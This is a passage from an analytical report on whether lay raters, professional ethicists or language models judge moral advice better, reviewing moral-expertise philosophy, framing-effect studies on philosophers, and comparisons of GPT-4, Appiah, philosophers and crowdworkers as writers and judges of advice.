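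| Absurd | Accept Tom's promise, because hospital beds dislike paperwork | The reason is nonsense |

In this table every flawed answer also has the wrong verdict, so a rater could get a perfect score by always choosing the answer that says to tell the doctor. The experiment would also need flawed answers with the right verdict, like the reply that told Lena to speak up because of the pharmacy's stock count. Raters should give their own verdict before they see any answers. After choosing, they should say what is wrong with the answer they rejected, because someone who picks the sound answer but can't name the other's flaw may have been lucky.

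The researchers would also have to separate skill from generosity. A rater who approves of everything will approve of all the sound answers without being able to tell them from the others. Psychologists deal with this problem by using a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of sound answers that raters approve, and F is the share of flawed answers that they approve. z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0. Raters who can't tell sound answers from flawed ones approve both equally often, so their d′ is 0 however generous they are.

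Suppose raters approved 80% of the sound answers, 60% of the plausible flawed ones and 5% of the absurd ones. Their d′ would be about 0.6 for plausible flaws and 2.5 for absurd ones. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, they would pick the sound answer in about 66% of comparisons with a plausible flawed answer and 96% of comparisons with an absurd one. They would score 81% on a test that used both kinds equally often, which would hide how poorly they detect plausible flaws, the errors a current model is more likely to make.

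The remedy would also depend on which flaw raters missed. If they missed only the false premise, developers could give them the medical facts. If they missed the omission but saw it as soon as someone mentioned the patient, a list of points to check might be enough. Missing the bad weighing would be more serious, because raters would have all the facts and still misjudge how much each one matters.

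Planted flaws may be easier or harder to see than the ones models produce on their own. Researchers could add a harder set by asking a strong model to write the most convincing case it can for the wrong verdict, then having people check every factual claim in it. The checkers can establish that a premise is false or that the answer leaves someone out. But to establish that an answer weighs the considerations badly, researchers would need judges with better moral judgment than the raters, or at least judges with opposed moral theories who each reject the answer for their own reasons.

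## Whether professional ethicists judge better than lay people

If any group has better moral judgment than lay raters, ethicists are the obvious candidates. Philosophers have debated for half a century whether ethicists' training improves their judgment, mostly with hospitals and government committees in mind, and psychologists have tested part of the claim that it does. Even if lay raters judge poorly, a developer would gain nothing by replacing them with ethicists who judge no better.

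### The case for moral experts

The philosopher C. D. Broad held that telling people what they ought to do was "no part of the professional business" of moral philosophers. Peter Singer challenged this view in his 1972 article "Moral Experts". Singer (2024) described the change in moral philosophy over his career as "startling".

Singer, in *Writings on an Ethical Life*, divides a moral decision into four tasks: gathering information, selecting what is relevant, combining it with a basic moral position, and guarding against bias, such as a meat-eater's wish to go on eating meat. Singer thinks moral philosophers have three advantages. They have practice in arguing and detecting invalid inferences, they know the moral concepts, and they can think about moral questions full-time, while most people have another job. He therefore expects them to reach sound conclusions more often than other people,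 though they can still make plenty of mistakes.

These advantages would help with some parts of Lena's question more than others. A philosopher might quickly notice that the polished answer treats "no one has been harmed" as settled when it isn't. But someone also has to find out how long the blood thinner acts, and a pharmacist would know that better. Singer's argument also depends on ethicists using the time they have, so an ethicist who compares forty pairs of replies an hour loses one of her advantages.

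Most philosophers believe that moral expertise exists. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 of them in 96 countries, and the vast majority thought that philosophical training and experience help in acquiring it. But they were judging their own profession, and they disagreed about what the expertise consists of. According to *Philosophers in research ethics committees*, only a few authors, including Singer, have argued that philosophers' ethical judgments are more likely to be true than other people's. The committee members interviewed for that study didn't regard themselves as ethics experts, but thought their background gave them some useful skills.

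### Common-sense morality

Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects the usual objections to moral expertise, including the objection that philosophers disagree too much. But he argues that modern moral philosophers ultimately base their theories on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people know and live by. If a theory implied that someone may let a patient bleed to spare another person's feelings, most philosophers would take this as a reason to reject the theory. Because ethicists rely on precepts that ordinary people already know, they can't easily claim special authority over them.

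This argument is stronger for moral precepts than for their application. Everyone who can add knows the rules of addition, but some people make fewer mistakes in long sums. Archard grants that philosophers may have a similar, limited expertise, in that only they can fully develop a set of moral judgments. In *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*, Gordon (2014) rejects the argument from common sense altogether. A developer may not need to settle this dispute, because a rater who applied ordinary precepts more carefully than other people would be useful either way.

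Archard also thinks that philosophers shouldn't want other people to defer to them, because deference conflicts with autonomy and democracy. That is a reason not to give ethicists the final say over a model's values, but it doesn't show that they would judge its answers badly.

### Why moral deference seems odd

The philosopher Sarah McGrath points out that it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable adviser said so, although nobody finds it odd to trust a stranger's directions to a museum. If there are moral facts and some people know them better than others, relying on those people should be just as ordinary. One explanation McGrath considers for the difference is that we can't check a moral adviser's record. We can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but we have no comparable independent access to the moral facts. If so, moral experts may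 exist, but other people have trouble recognising them.

Alison Hills, another philosopher, argues that a person who defers lacks moral understanding. To understand why an act is wrong, a person must be able to explain the reasons in her own words, draw the conclusion from them herself, and reach the right conclusion in similar cases where the reasons differ. Someone who takes a friend's word may know that Lena should tell the doctor, but not know what Lena should do if Tom had given the patient an extra vitamin pill instead. Hills thinks a person can rarely gain this understanding just by being told the answer.

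These arguments are about people who take moral views on trust, so they don't rule out hiring ethicists as raters. But a developer who records only which answer an ethicist chose is also taking her verdict on trust. Asking her to explain her choice would help. Researchers could also test her for the abilities Hills lists, for example by changing the drug to a vitamin pill and seeing whether her verdict and reasons change in the right way.

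### Choosing an expert without being one

A company that wants to hire a moral expert has to recognise one. The philosopher Michael Cholbi calls this the credentials problem. Only people who aren't moral experts need an expert's advice, but they can't tell whether an adviser's answers to hard questions are correct.

Alvin Goldman described the same difficulty for expertise in general. He imagined a novice facing two experts with opposite views and listed five kinds of evidence she could use to choose between them. Suppose a company has to choose between two ethicists who disagree about whether Lena owes Tom a chance to report himself first. The company would have trouble using any of the five.

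| Evidence | Difficulty for the company |
|---|---|
| The ethicists' arguments | Managers may mistake a quick, fluent reply for a good one |
| Agreement from other ethicists | It adds little if they all follow the same teacher |
| Credentials | A doctorate shows that other philosophers approved of someone's work, not that her verdicts are right |
| Interests and biases | Managers can find out who pays an ethicist, but may not notice a prejudice they share with her |
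| Track record | No later event shows whose verdict was correct |

Goldman thought that a track record might be a novice's best evidence of expertise. A person who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the predicted eclipse happens. No similar observation can confirm a moral judgment, but a company can check factual predictions an ethicist makes, such as how a patient will react to bad news.

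Cholbi (2018) argues in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that moral experts need to know moral theory to give expert advice. If he is right, hiring ethicists is even harder, because the company would have to know which theories are worth knowing. If it instead hired ethicists who agree with its staff, much as OpenAI screened contractors for agreement with its researchers, they would share the staff's moral mistakes.

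The credentials problem is less serious when people can recognise a good point someone else makes. A manager might not think of the patient's continuing risk, but would see that it matters once an ethicist mentioned it. A company could therefore judge ethicists partly by how often they raise points that its staff had missed but then accept as important. This would help it find people who notice what others miss, but not people who weigh considerations well.

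A critic of lay raters who claims that ethicists judge better also needs evidence besides her own agreement with the ethicists' verdicts.

### Effects of order and wording

Psychologists can get evidence on whether ethicists judge better by checking whether people's judgments change with things that shouldn't matter. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, explain that a defender of philosophers has to show that their intuitions differ from other people's and that irrelevant factors influence them less.

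Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested this with several kinds of dilemma. One was the trolley problem, in which someone saves five people either by diverting the trolley towards one person (Switch) or by shoving one person into its path (Push). The researchers varied which version people saw first. The table, with figures from Schwitzgebel (2011), shows how many people then rated the two acts as equally good or bad.

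| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics outside philosophy | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics (91 people) | 50% | 75% |

People's opinions of Switch are less stable than their opinions of Push, so those who have just condemned Push tend to judge Switch more harshly to be consistent. The differences between the groups were small enough that they could be due to chance. Among philosophers, the gap of 19 percentage points means that the order of the cases would have changed the answers of at least 19 in 100.

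Order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked them about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving others. According to Schwitzgebel (2015), 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. The philosophers may have been choosing a principle to justify the judgment they had just made.

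The follow-up study did not reproduce that result, but it did reproduce the effects on judgments of cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 academics from other fields. One case involved a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. Some participants chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Others read about the same programmes described by how many people would die. A second case, about a nuclear accident, had the same structure.

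Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the text mentioned deaths and only 32% when it mentioned people saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. Averaged over the two wordings, philosophers chose the gamble about 56% of the time, so they were right about 56% of the time if the gamble was the better programme and about 44% if it was the worse one. If the two programmes were equally good, nobody chose wrongly, but the wording still swayed nearly half of the philosophers.

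The researchers also looked for what might reduce these effects. They told half the participants to think about alternative descriptions of each case and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Those participants took about twice as long, but order and wording affected them just as much. Philosophers who said they were experts on these very problems did no better, nor did those who said their opinions had been stable beforehand.

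### Objections and a small advantage

The philosopher Regina Rini found the results puzzling, because philosophers who already know the trolley problem should remember their answer. She suggested that those who changed their answers may have had no settled view and wouldn't base a theory on those answers. The follow-up study asked participants how stable their opinions were, partly to test this idea. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's blog post, Rini replied that professionals may be reluctant to call their own opinions unstable, so the question might not identify those without settled views.

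People may also have read "200 people will be saved" in the disease case as meaning that at least 200 will be saved, which would make the safe programme more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then have had the same effect whether the case came first or second, and it didn't.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and lay people on five scenarios, each with a different kind of potentially misleading framing. Overall, the framing affected both groups. The effect was somewhat larger for lay people, but the difference was not statistically significant.

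The philosophers may have had an advantage in a case about a shark. A man can save five swimmers by making a noise that draws the shark towards him, but the shark will kill a fisherman on the way. Participants judged whether he should make the noise, in a question that ended by mentioning either the swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed. The wording had a statistically significant effect on lay people's answers but not on philosophers'. This is weak evidence that the groups differ, because an effect can be significant in one group and fall just short in another that responds almost identically. In the comments below the article, Wiegmann acknowledged that the shark result would not be significant after correcting for the testing of several scenarios, although he expected it to replicate.

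Horvath and Wiegmann's results also weaken an earlier argument against philosophers' moral expertise. Tobia and colleagues had reported that philosophers' judgments, like other people's, depended on whether the question was about themselves or someone else. Horvath and Wiegmann found no significant effect of this kind in either group and suspect there isn't one.

These experiments count against the idea that training in philosophy gives people generally steadier judgment. They don't refute Singer's argument, because he was thinking of people with plenty of time to gather information. But participants in the follow-up study typically spent 49 seconds on the first trolley case, or 98 seconds if the researchers had told them to reflect. The experiments are more relevant to how well ethicists would judge if a developer paid them to choose quickly between short texts.

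### Verdicts, arguments and what a case turns on

Ethicists could be better than lay people at one part of moral judgment but not others. They might reach the right verdict more often, spot bad arguments faster, or be more likely to notice the morally important features of a case.

The evidence doesn't show that ethicists reach better verdicts than lay people, but it comes mostly from artificial dilemmas about life and death, and it measures the stability of judgments rather than their accuracy. Two groups that are equally sensitive to wording could still differ in how often they give good advice about a friend's mistake at work. Better knowledge of concepts doesn't guarantee better judgments. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* describes a study of how people use language that found some differences in conceptual competence between philosophers and lay people, but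 the philosophers' judgments were not appreciably more accurate.

There is better evidence that philosophers outperform lay people at spotting bad arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 finding by Deanna Kuhn that philosophy graduate students were substantially better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. They also cite research in which philosophers did better on a short set of arithmetic problems designed to prompt a wrong first answer. People who are already good at arguing may be more likely to study philosophy, which would matter to a company that hoped to train its lay raters rather than hire philosophers. In one study, a 40-hour course in formal logic did not improve undergraduates' performance on a well-known reasoning puzzle.

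None of this research tested whether philosophers can find a flaw in a well-written moral argument such as the polished answer. Skill in argument can also help people defend a judgment they reached for bad reasons. In the follow-up study, philosophers' opinions about whether it is worse to harm someone face to face depended on which trolley case they had just read, but the case had no clear effect on other academics' opinions.

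It is hardest to say whether ethicists or lay people are better at noticing what matters most in a case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research by the psychologist James Rest in which philosophers showed more sophisticated moral reasoning. Rest's test is relevant because people taking it choose which considerations matter most in a dilemma. But they score higher for choosing considerations of general principle, which philosophers discuss in their work. Philosophers and lay people tied in the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, but that doesn't settle the question, because lay raters judged the answers.

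Practical experience may matter more than philosophy in many cases. In *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014) base their account of expertise on tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and can't fully put into words. An experienced nurse might see at once that the next dose is the urgent problem in Lena's case, while an ethicist with no hospital experience might start with the duties of friendship. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* observes that many cases of ethical uncertainty stem from clinical or factual uncertainty, such as uncertainty about whether a patient is in pain.

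### Disagreement among ethicists

One way to judge raters is to compare their verdicts with ethicists', but ethicists often disagree. About 60% of the philosophers in the follow-up study endorsed the doctrine of double effect, so two picked at random would agree about it only 52% of the time, and nearly a third of random panels of five would have a majority against it. A lay rater's score could therefore depend on who was on the panel. The doctrine is famously disputed, so these figures overstate how much philosophers disagree about everyday questions, but a developer might want experts most for disputed questions.

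Recruitment can also influence the panel's verdict. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* sought a balanced sample of experts in moral philosophy by contacting both groups with utilitarian leanings (utilitarians judge acts by their effects on everyone's well-being) and groups opposed to utilitarianism. A company that contacted only one side could get a confident and nearly unanimous panel whose verdicts mainly reflected the company's choice of whom to ask.

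Ethicists could disagree and still be experts, just as doctors disagree about difficult diagnoses and still know more medicine than their patients. But disagreement limits how reliable ethicists can be on average, because when they split 60 to 40 over a question with one right answer, at most 60% of them are right. Outsiders can't tell from credentials which side is right, since both sides have them.

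Ethicists also agree about more than their published disputes suggest. According to *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, clinical ethicists accept many of the same working rules, such as that a patient who is capable of deciding may refuse all treatment. They can share these rules while disagreeing about which moral theory explains them. A panel could use the rules to check an answer about a medical case for errors.

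A defender of ethicists can add that people who disagree on a conclusion may still agree on which arguments are poor. One ethicist might think that Lena should give Tom ten minutes to report himself, and another that she should call the doctor at once. Both would reject the argument that she can keep quiet because the patient looks well. If ethicists from opposed schools reliably found the same faults, a developer could have them mark faults in answers without needing them to agree on a verdict.

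Opposed ethicists should be able to agree that a premise is false, that a conclusion doesn't follow or that an answer ignores someone, but they will probably agree less about how much a consideration should count. If Lena had already promised Tom to say nothing, some ethicists would count the promise as a serious reason for silence, though one outweighed by the danger to the patient. Others would count it only to the extent that breaking it would do harm. They would agree that she should tell the doctor, but could disagree about whether an answer that didn't mention the promise left out something important.

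## The same moral responses judged by lay people, experts and models

Showing experts and lay people the same answers is a direct way to find out whether they judge differently. Researchers have done this with moral advice, conversations about personal troubles and the writing of a well-known philosopher. A study that keeps the same judges but changes who writes the answers compares the writers instead, and only as those judges see them.

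### GPT-4 and Appiah before three panels

In the autumn of 2023, Meincke and colleagues collected readers' opinions of GPT-4's advice and Appiah's published advice on twenty dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, the column that Dillion and colleagues also used. Meincke's team chose only dilemmas that appeared after GPT-4's release, so the model is unlikely to have learned Appiah's replies in training. They also gave it one of his replies as a sample, to make the two sets of advice more alike in style.

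Three panels read the advice without knowing who had written it: 100 people from Prolific, 69 MBA students at the Wharton School, and 17 experts in ethical decision-making. The researchers had invited 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi). Some members of each panel scored single replies for usefulness, and the others saw both replies to a dilemma and chose the more useful one. The table shows the choices, and its last column converts the paper's 95% confidence intervals into percentages.

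| Panel | Chose GPT-4's advice | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific participants | 59.6% | 53–68% |
| MBA students | 51.3% | 43–60% |
| Experts | 55.5% | 34–75% |

The experts also leaned towards the model, but only 11 of them made these choices, so their figure is weak evidence against Marcus's objection to trusting crowdworkers over Appiah. Their share corresponds to 61 choices out of 110, and switching six of those to Appiah would have produced a tie. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of choosing GPT-4 with even odds, was 1.23, with an interval from 0.51 to 3.00. That interval ranges from experts like these choosing Appiah's advice about two times in three to choosing GPT-4's three times in four. A study would need about 650 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55.5%, and more if each expert made several.

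The same uncertainty prevents any firm comparison between panels. The experts may have liked GPT-4's advice more than the Prolific participants did, or much less.

Even with thousands of experts, similar percentages would not show that lay people and experts judged alike. Suppose most lay people preferred GPT-4's advice in 11 of the 20 dilemmas, and most experts also preferred it in 11. Those could be mostly different dilemmas, and the two groups could agree on as few as two of the 20. Finding out whether they prefer the same answers requires comparing their choices on each dilemma.

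The composition of the panel also matters, because clergy and academics bring different kinds of expertise. A pastor may have spent decades advising people in trouble without studying moral philosophy, while an academic may know the theories but rarely advise anyone. Both backgrounds could help, but a combined percentage could hide a disagreement between the two groups. If the academics had strongly preferred Appiah and the clergy had strongly preferred GPT-4, the total might still have been near one half.

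All three panels judged usefulness, which can differ from moral quality. Lena might find advice on wording an awkward conversation with Tom useful, even if she should put something else first. She might also find an answer more useful because it is easier to act on. Meincke and colleagues nevertheless write that their results affirm that AI can deliver ethical advice of expert quality, though their evidence is that readers found the advice useful.

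The scores for single replies are also inconclusive. Across all three panels, GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.26 points lower to 0.48 higher. That rules out a large overall lead for Appiah in perceived usefulness. But only six experts scored single replies, so the result mostly reflects the opinions of lay people and business students.

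### Knowing the source, and seeing the advice

The pilot study led to a larger experiment with 642 lay people from Prolific, each of whom considered five of the pilot's dilemmas. One group saw no advice and said whether they would rather hear from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI in only 27.4% of cases. The other two groups read both replies, but only one group saw labels naming the source. These two groups' choices showed the penalty for AI authorship. The group that saw the labels chose the AI in 46.8% of cases.

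Meincke and colleagues interpret the rise from 27.4% to 46.8% as a sign that people become less averse to AI advice once they see how good it is, though they say that a change in the question may explain part of the rise. The first group said whose advice they would like to receive, while the second said which of two texts was more useful. The workers surveyed by Howe and colleagues had answered those two kinds of question differently. Meincke and colleagues also report that a programming error removed the attention checks planned after each dilemma.

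The comparison between labelled and unlabelled advice is cleaner because both groups answered the same question about the same texts. The participants' scores also changed with the labels. People who knew who had written the advice scored Appiah's 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's. Without labels, GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

In four of the twenty dilemmas, people chose the AI less often after reading its advice than the first group had without reading any. Meincke and colleagues found that these four were less emotional than the rest. One was about moving unattended beach gear and another about paying admission to a Confederate historical site, whereas other dilemmas involved matters such as infidelity. In these four, Appiah also told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4 was more abstract.

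This pattern suggests that lay readers judge advice by its content as well as its fluency, since they seem to have noticed when an adviser avoided the question. But the researchers looked for the explanation after seeing the results, and four dilemmas are too few to separate the effect of a calm subject from that of a clear answer. A preference for clear instructions would also raise the ratings of confident bad answers as much as those of confident good ones. In Lena's case, it might favour the plain answer, which tells her at once whom to inform, but it would equally favour a reply that firmly told her to stay out of it.

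### Philosophers' answers, scored by lay people

Kilov and colleagues presented their experiments at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Only lay people scored the answers, so the tie between philosophers and lay writers reflects lay opinion. How the researchers collected and chose the answers may also have affected the result.

Each writer, human or model, listed up to five features of a case that the person in it should consider, and divided 100 points among them to show how much each mattered. The writer then gave a reason for each feature, recommended an action and named any further information that would help. This format left less room for graceful prose than an advice column does, but the researchers still list differences in style as a limitation of their study.

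Using only the best answer from each group probably favoured the lay writers, because they supplied more answers to choose from. In the second experiment, 12 philosophers with expertise in moral philosophy and 22 lay writers each answered three cases, which gave three philosophers' answers and five or six lay answers per case. If the quality of answers in both groups followed bell curves of the same width, the best of three would be on average about 0.85 standard deviations above its group's mean, and the best of five about 1.16 above. Selection would then have helped the lay writers by about a third of a standard deviation more than it helped the philosophers.

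The researchers selected the human answers partly for quality. Among the lay answers that named real moral features in enough detail, they took the one with the most extensive and persuasive justifications. For philosophers, they also considered sophistication and depth of analysis. Lay raters might not value sophistication, so this criterion could have favored answers that impressed other philosophers more than they impressed the raters. For each model, the researchers used the first answer it gave, without selecting for quality.

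### Familiar cases and new ones

The table shows where the models' scores for identifying morally relevant features and for weighing them fell between the first experiment and the second. The scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, with the lay writers' answers at zero. "No clear difference" means the score did not differ significantly from zero.

| Writer | Features, published cases | Features, new cases | Weighing, published cases | Weighing, new cases |
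|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | No clear difference | +0.28 | No clear difference |
| OpenAI's o1 | +0.24 | No clear difference | +0.25 | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 | +0.18 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
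| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | −0.21 | No clear difference | −0.17 |
| Philosophers | Not tested | No clear difference | Not tested | No clear difference |

Claude's score of −0.35 means a rater would choose its answer over the lay writer's about 41% of the time. On the new cases, no model did significantly better or worse than the lay writers at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini did better than them at naming missing information.

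Kilov and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to how the cases were written. In a published case, Emma reviews a product that she thinks could harm its users, and the question is whether she should criticise it publicly or stay silent to protect her relationship with the company. The writer has already identified the conflict for the reader. In a new case, Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. The floors are covered with boxes, and three thin children in threadbare clothes try to hug him. He rejects the home, and his boss tells him not to mention what he saw to anyone. The case also mentions the recent rain, a passing train and Ethan's height, but not neglect, so the reader has to work out that the children matter more than the cat.

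This explanation is plausible, but the experiments differed in more than their possible overlap with training data. The second experiment used new lay writers, whose answers set the zero point, so better answers from them would have lowered every model's score. That can't easily explain the whole decline, because it should have lowered the scores about equally, and Claude's score for identifying features fell by 0.49 while DeepSeek's fell by 0.31. Some of this difference could be chance. The raters also changed. Most of those in the first experiment lived in the United States or Canada, while nearly three-quarters of those in the second lived in the United Kingdom.

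The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite the new cases in less morally loaded language. GPT-4o then answered those cases itself, and it was one of the three models that raters did not mark down. This may be a coincidence, but a fairer test would use cases that none of the models being compared had edited.

The new cases were also harder for the raters to judge. In one of them, Julian has just read a book about the intelligence of octopuses when his grandmother, at her eightieth birthday dinner, proudly serves him grilled octopus. A philosopher might list the animal's capacity to suffer first. A rater who had never thought about octopuses could find this point brilliant or irrelevant. Raters who miss a morally important feature themselves may penalise the writer who found it. This could explain the tie between philosophers and lay writers, and asking a few philosophers to score the same pairs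 would have shown whether it did.

### Three kinds of judge on the same conversations

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared experts, crowdworkers and models as judges of the same 200 conversations, in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to be supportive. The judges answered questions about the supporter's replies, such as whether the replies validated the person's emotions or gave unsolicited advice. The 21 questions came from four questionnaires, each used for 50 of the conversations.

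The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − D(observed) / D(chance)

D(observed) is the average squared gap between two judges' scores for the same conversation. D(chance) is the average squared gap after one judge's scores are shuffled and paired with the other's. If D(observed) is 1.2 and D(chance) is 3.0, κ is 0.6. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

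Across the 21 questions, the median agreement (κ) between experts was 0.58. It was 0.60 between the experts' median score and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.33 between the experts' median score and the crowdworkers'. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed similarly to Gemini. The gap between crowdworkers and experts varied widely across questions.

| Question about the reply | Experts with each other | Experts with Gemini | Experts with crowdworkers |
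|---|---|---|---|
| Did it encourage the person to say more? | 0.62–0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Did it offer practical advice or help? | 0.69–0.81 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Would the person feel understood? | 0.51–0.62 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Did it express warmth or concern? | 0.35–0.56 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Did it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.35–0.51 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Experts agreed most about features visible in the text, such as questions and advice, and less about whether the supporter had shown understanding. Ethicists may likewise agree more about what moral advice leaves out than about how well it weighs the considerations it includes.

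Crowdworkers scored the replies higher on average than the experts did on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts thought this dismissed the other person's feelings by treating the trouble as something everyone has. One of four crowdworkers agreed, but the others thought the remark validated the person's emotions, showed understanding or encouraged the person to say more. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay people may give credit for good intentions instead of judging the words. A rater who does this might also be lenient towards the polished answer to Lena, which is clearly well meant.

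Crowdworkers who score more generously than experts lower κ even when both rank the conversations the same way. For example, if a crowdworker scored every conversation one point higher than an expert did, and the expert's scores had a variance of 1.5, κ would be 0.75 instead of 1. In a preference comparison, this crowdworker would still choose the same response as the expert, because both responses would get the extra point. The low agreement between crowdworkers and experts may therefore exaggerate how often they would prefer different responses. Generosity can't explain all of the low agreement, though, because three crowdworkers who read the same sentence in three different ways disagree about what it does.

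### Limits of the comparison with empathy

The model's advantage over the crowd comes partly from preparation. Its prompt contained a summary of the research on empathic communication and, for each set of conversations, three examples that experts had already scored. Most crowdworkers had only the questions and little or no training. One set of annotators received up to an hour of training, but they still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other on the simple question of whether a reply explored the other person's feelings.

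The experts were also an unusually close group. All three are co-authors of the paper, and the junior one had trained with one of the two professors. Shared training could raise their agreement with each other without making their judgments more accurate. The κ calculation also slightly favored the model. The researchers compared Gemini with the median of three experts, which is steadier than any single expert's score, but compared the experts with each other one at a time. The model's κ of 0.60 against the experts' 0.58 therefore doesn't mean it judges better than they do.

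Even a perfect result would not carry over directly to moral judgment. A judge of empathic communication assesses how a reply treats its reader, but a judge of moral advice must also consider people outside the conversation. The plain answer to Lena never acknowledges how hard her position is, so an expert in empathic communication would rightly give it a low score for validating her emotions and give the polished answer a very high one. All the judges could agree on these scores even though the plain answer is the one that protects the patient.

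The study shows that experts can agree on a subject with no objective test, and that crowdworkers can fall well short of it. It also gives a reason for caution about model graders. Gemini came close to the experts on most questions, so its average performance would have hidden how badly it did at recognising replies that dismissed someone's feelings, a serious fault in a supporter.

### Picking out the real philosopher

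Experts had a clearer advantage over lay people in an experiment on telling a philosopher's answers from a model's. For *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel and his colleagues trained GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and the model, and kept four of the model's answers to each question without choosing the best ones. Participants saw all five answers to each question and tried to pick out Dennett's.

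*On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) reports how well people could tell Dennett's answers to ten questions from a language model's. Experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time and readers of philosophy blogs 48%, compared with 20% for random guessing. Both groups did worse than the researchers had expected. The 98 ordinary participants did little better than chance. On two of the questions, experts picked one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

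A simple model helps to interpret the 51%. Suppose that an expert recognises Dennett's answer in a share k of cases and otherwise guesses among the five. Then

0.51 = k + 0.2 × (1 − k)

which makes k about 0.39. The experts would have truly recognised his answer about four times in ten. The real process was probably less tidy, since an expert who rules out two answers before guessing has a better chance than one in five.

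Recognising Dennett's answer is different from judging its quality. An expert might identify it from a favourite phrase or a position he had defended in print, even if another answer was better argued, while a lay reader might find it the most convincing of the five and still think a machine had written it. Participants were not asked which answer was best, and the questions were philosophical rather than requests for moral advice. GPT-3 also dates from 2020, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well anyone could pick out a current model's answers.

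People who had studied Dennett's work closely often didn't notice where the model departed from his views. This counts against one assumption behind the case for expert raters, that fluent imitation misleads only the uninformed. An ethicist reading a polished argument about Lena would have even less to go on, because there would be no body of work to compare it with.

### Where lay and expert judgments diverge

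Lay people and experts gave the most similar judgments when the question was broad, and the least similar when it required learned knowledge. All three panels leaned only slightly towards GPT-4 when asked which advice was more useful. Experienced and inexperienced judges differed when the task required knowledge of Dennett's style or the standards of supportive communication. If this pattern holds for moral advice, lay raters would differ from ethicists more when judging a particular fault in an argument than when giving an overall preference.

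The studies' different methods of comparison may explain part of this pattern. Kumar and colleagues compared scores for each conversation, but Meincke and colleagues compared each panel's overall share, which hides disagreement about individual dilemmas. The three panels might disagree about Appiah's dilemmas as much as the experts and crowdworkers disagreed about empathy.

Crowdworkers, however, agreed with the experts about warmth at least as well as Gemini did, so some judgments need little training. The blog readers' result suggests that specialist knowledge adds little to a general interest in philosophy, although many of those readers may have training in the subject.

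The most important exception depends on the criterion for a good reply. In some of the conversations, the people who had asked for support also scored the replies. On six questions with such scores, these people agreed more with the crowdworkers (median κ = 0.33) than with the experts (median κ = 0.11). Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowdworkers and the people seeking support may both have been generous, which would bring their scores closer together without any shared insight. But if a reply is good to the extent that it makes the recipient feel heard, the crowdworkers were the better judges, regardless of how much the experts agreed with each other.

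The recipient's reaction is a poorer criterion for moral advice. Lena can say whether a reply made her feel understood, and lay raters may be good at predicting her answer. But whether the advice was good depends largely on what happens to the patient, who will never read the reply.

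## Haste, low pay and the averaging of many raters

A crowdworker's mistaken rating may reflect her working conditions more than her moral judgment. If so, a developer could get better ratings by giving the same people more time and higher pay. It could also keep the conditions the same and average several ratings of each answer, in the hope that the mistakes cancel out.

### How many people pay attention

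Researchers running online studies test whether participants are paying attention and drop the data of those who aren't, so the number they drop is a rough measure of carelessness. Meincke and colleagues dropped answers given less than 20 seconds after the dilemma appeared. Krügel and colleagues kept only people who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. Landes and colleagues used attention checks. Persson and Tinghög (2023) did too in *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, an experiment on how people divide money and what they think of trades such as the sale of kidneys.

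| Study | Participants | Failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Meincke and colleagues | Prolific workers, $15 each | 3% of answers (16 of 533) |
| Meincke and colleagues | MBA students, unpaid | 15% of answers (46 of 309) |
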